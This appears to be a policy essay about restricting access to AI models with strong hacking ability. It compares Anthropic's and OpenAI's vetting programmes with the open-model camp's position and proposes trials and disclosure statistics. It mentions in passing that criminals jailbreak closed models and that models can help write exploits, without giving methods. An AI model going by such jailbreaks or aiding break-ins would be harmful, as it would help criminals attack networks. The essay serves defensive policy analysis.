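It is hardest to measure how much more a new model would help attackers. The Alliance tends to compare a new open model with closed ones that criminals can jailbreak, while Anthropic compares a world that has Mythos-class attackers with one that doesn't yet. The fair comparison is with the best model that anyone can already download. Researchers could give groups of moderately skilled testers the same practice network and time limit, let some groups use the best open model and others the restricted one, and count the break-ins. If the groups did about equally well, restricting the stronger model would achieve little. OpenAI's 95% and 1.5% figures don't measure this difference, because both are for its own models.

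Defenders' patching speed is easier to measure, because most of the records exist. Anthropic and its partners could publish the share of serious flaws patched, and the share of users protected, at 30, 90 and 180 days after each report. They could also choose at random which open-source projects get a paid engineer along with the reports. If the funded projects cleared their backlogs, it would make sense to restrict access for a short period and fund repairs during that time. If they didn't, waiting longer before a release probably wouldn't help.

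The two sides also disagree about who gets left out. Under Anthropic's rules, an independent researcher can get Defense access but can't join the level that allows users to write exploits, however good the researcher's record. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks, but is starting with the United States. A European grid operator that wants Anthropic's highest level has to satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic. The companies announce how many organisations they have let in, and could settle much of the argument by also publishing how many applied, how long applicants waited, and how many were refused, by country and size.

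When Anthropic and OpenAI choose which defenders get access, they also choose which security firms can offer the best service, and they make money from the access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Alliance has interests too, since NVIDIA sells the chips that companies need to run open models themselves.

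Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be best suited to do this work in the long term, and that still looks right. Involving the US government gives Anthropic less sole control over the decisions, but it doesn't help a foreign company that distrusts that government. An independent panel could judge a sample of past applications without knowing what the developer had decided. If the panel often approved small firms that the developer had turned away, or rejected the developer's large customers, someone else should do the vetting.

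Vetting also gets harder as a programme grows, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. If each member has a 0.1% chance in a year of letting a criminal use its access, the chance of at least one such case is 18% with 200 members and 86% with 2,000. Hosting the model limits the damage, because the developer can notice the misuse and cut it off.

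The best reason for now to restrict the strongest models is that a developer can't take back weights it has released, whereas it can always admit more defenders later. This applies only to models that are clearly better at attacking than anything already public, so a developer should have to show that its model still is. It doesn't justify restricting testing software. A developer that restricts its model should also arrange help within hours for a company in Hugging Face's position, which can't wait two days to be vetted.
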